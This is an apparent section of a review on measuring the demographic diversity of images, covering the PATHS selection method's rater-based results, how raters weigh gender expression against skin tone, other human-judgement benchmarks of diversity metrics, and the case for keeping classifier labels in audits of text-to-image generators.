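Srinivasan and colleagues tested PATHS on two collections of existing images from Google Image Search. The Occupations collection has many drawings and pictures in which people are small, so a method that rewards any visual variety should do badly on it. The Diverse People collection is mostly close-ups of people, with about a tenth of the images added through searches such as "handsome elderly man". This collection should expose methods that measure too few attributes.

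For each search, raters compared the nine selected images with the nine most relevant ones and said which set showed a more diverse group of people. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that favoured the selected images minus the percentage that favoured the most relevant ones, with α set to 0.5.

| Method | Occupations | Diverse People | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.2 | 23.8 | 14.0 |
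| Skin tone and gender | 31.2 | 42.1 | 36.6 |
| All of CoCa's numbers | −30.5 | 55.6 | 12.5 |
| Text phrases only | 28.2 | 52.2 | 40.2 |
| Human judgements only | 8.4 | 12.0 | 10.2 |
| PATHS | 57.9 | 53.9 | 55.9 |

The paper's headline average for PATHS is 55.5%, slightly below the figure in its detailed results. This is the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the new set minus the percentage in which they preferred the old one, not a 55.5% increase in diversity. For example, the result would be 55.5% if raters preferred the new set in 70% of comparisons and the old one in 14.5%.

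The search for "bride" shows what a method limited to skin tone and gender can miss. PATHS returned a bride in traditional Chinese dress and a bride in a wheelchair. The skin-tone and gender method returned a Black bride surrounded by her wedding party, apparently in part because the picture also contained men.

It is less clear that attributes like these explain the higher average. In direct comparisons, PATHS beat the skin-tone and gender method by 33.5 points on Occupations but by only 13.6 on Diverse People. If these attributes explained the higher average, PATHS should have had a larger advantage on Diverse People, where disability and cultural dress are much better represented. The Diverse People test was also probably easier for PATHS, because the phrases that defined the space and the searches that added varied people both drew on the experts' list of attributes.

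The evidence for adjusting the space to human judgements is mixed. PATHS did much better than the text phrases alone when raters compared each with the original ranking, but its average lead was only 1.1 points when raters compared the two directly. The adjusted space still failed to reproduce the raters' ordering for 66.4% of the test triplets. Guessing would fail for 67% to 83%, depending on how many of the triplets require a full ordering.

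### Whose sense of difference

The raters tended to give gender expression more weight than skin tone. Srinivasan and colleagues showed them 100 sets of three otherwise similar people, in which one person differed from the other two in skin tone and another differed in gender expression. In 81 sets, the raters chose the person whose gender expression differed as the most different. Larger gaps in skin tone could change this result. Raters also consistently picked out a person in a hijab from two people in Western clothes, and in two further tests most of them considered a hijab a bigger difference than skin tone.

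A score fitted to these judgements would give skin tone little weight. It would make sense for predicting which set of pictures viewers will call diverse, but it would be a poor way to audit colorism, because a generator that drew only light-skinned people could still score well by varying their clothes. Raters' agreement that a difference is noticeable doesn't establish how much it should count.

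The tests also relied on only eight raters, and the panel's members were mostly highly educated and based in the United States. Community studies have found that people from neighbouring countries, or from different castes, notice different faults in the same pictures. Srinivasan and colleagues left applying PATHS to generated images for future work.

### Tests against human judgements

In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) tested the Vendi Score on generated pictures of food, nature and objects. They collected 24,591 ratings from 20 people, who compared sets of eight images from five generators on one named attribute at a time, such as the colour of apples. Excluding ties, the set that raters judged more diverse also had the higher Vendi Score about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.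 Agreement rose to about 80% when the raters had counted clearly more variety in one set.

A pilot study tested how much the wording of the question matters. When raters compared sets of four images without being told the attribute, only 30.0% of their answers matched the expected ones. Naming the attribute raised this to 82.5%. Because the expected answers depended on that attribute, the lower figure shows that "more diverse" is too vague a question to have one answer, not that people are bad at judging diversity. The final test of PATHS asked about diversity of people in general, so two raters could have preferred the same set for unrelated reasons.

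Albuquerque and colleagues suggest that their approach could measure demographic diversity without classifiers. Raters would still have to count, for example, the skin tones they saw, and each rater would have to decide where one tone ends and the next begins.

Another test, in *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), used pictures of people but measured diversity more narrowly, by how similar the faces in a group picture are. When 25 people judged 22 pairs of pictures, average face similarity correlated with their judgements at 0.91, and another face-based measure at 1.0. Each pair compared the paper's own method with an unmodified generator, so the differences may have been easy to see. Because the measure compares individuals, five White men with distinct faces could get an excellent score.

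Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön showed raters two pictures of the same scene, without revealing which method had made each, and asked which had more diversity in race and gender. This can show whether viewers notice a change measured by a classifier, but asking only about race and gender leaves out the same things the classifiers do.

The PATHS test is the only one of these that compares a label-free method with a label-based one on pictures of people. Its result supports using a broader space to choose among existing pictures, but it is still unknown whether such a space would be better for scoring a generator.

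### The case for keeping classifiers

Classifier labels can show which group is missing from a set of images, but a single similarity score cannot. In the earlier example, a set of two light-skinned men and two light-skinned women scored 1.75, as did a set of two light-skinned men and two dark-skinned men. A developer would need to add darker-skinned people to the first set and women to the second. For this reason, Luccioni and colleagues call aggregate diversity scores only a first step, and they went on to examine which identities were rare. Abstract scores are also harder for lay readers to follow than a bar chart of labels. *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025) raises this difficulty about diversity metrics in general.

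Classifiers are cheaper and more repeatable than fresh human ratings. They have less of an advantage over a fixed embedding, which is also cheap to run and gives the same result every time. But building PATHS required four ratings for each of 30,000 triplets, and the regions in *Stable Bias* could shift if an auditor added another generator's reference images.

An auditor can also use a classifier's known error rates to correct a total, but can't do the same for a similarity score of 0.8 between two people, because nobody can say what the correct score would be.

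*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* combines race labels with a measure of how similar the images within each group are. If a generator drew nearly the same face for every Black person, this measure could reveal it, while a count of labels would not. But the embedding used to measure similarity could mislead an auditor, because a model trained mostly on light-skinned faces might place dark-skinned people close together even if they looked very different. An auditor could check for this by applying the same embedding to equally varied photographs of real people from each group.
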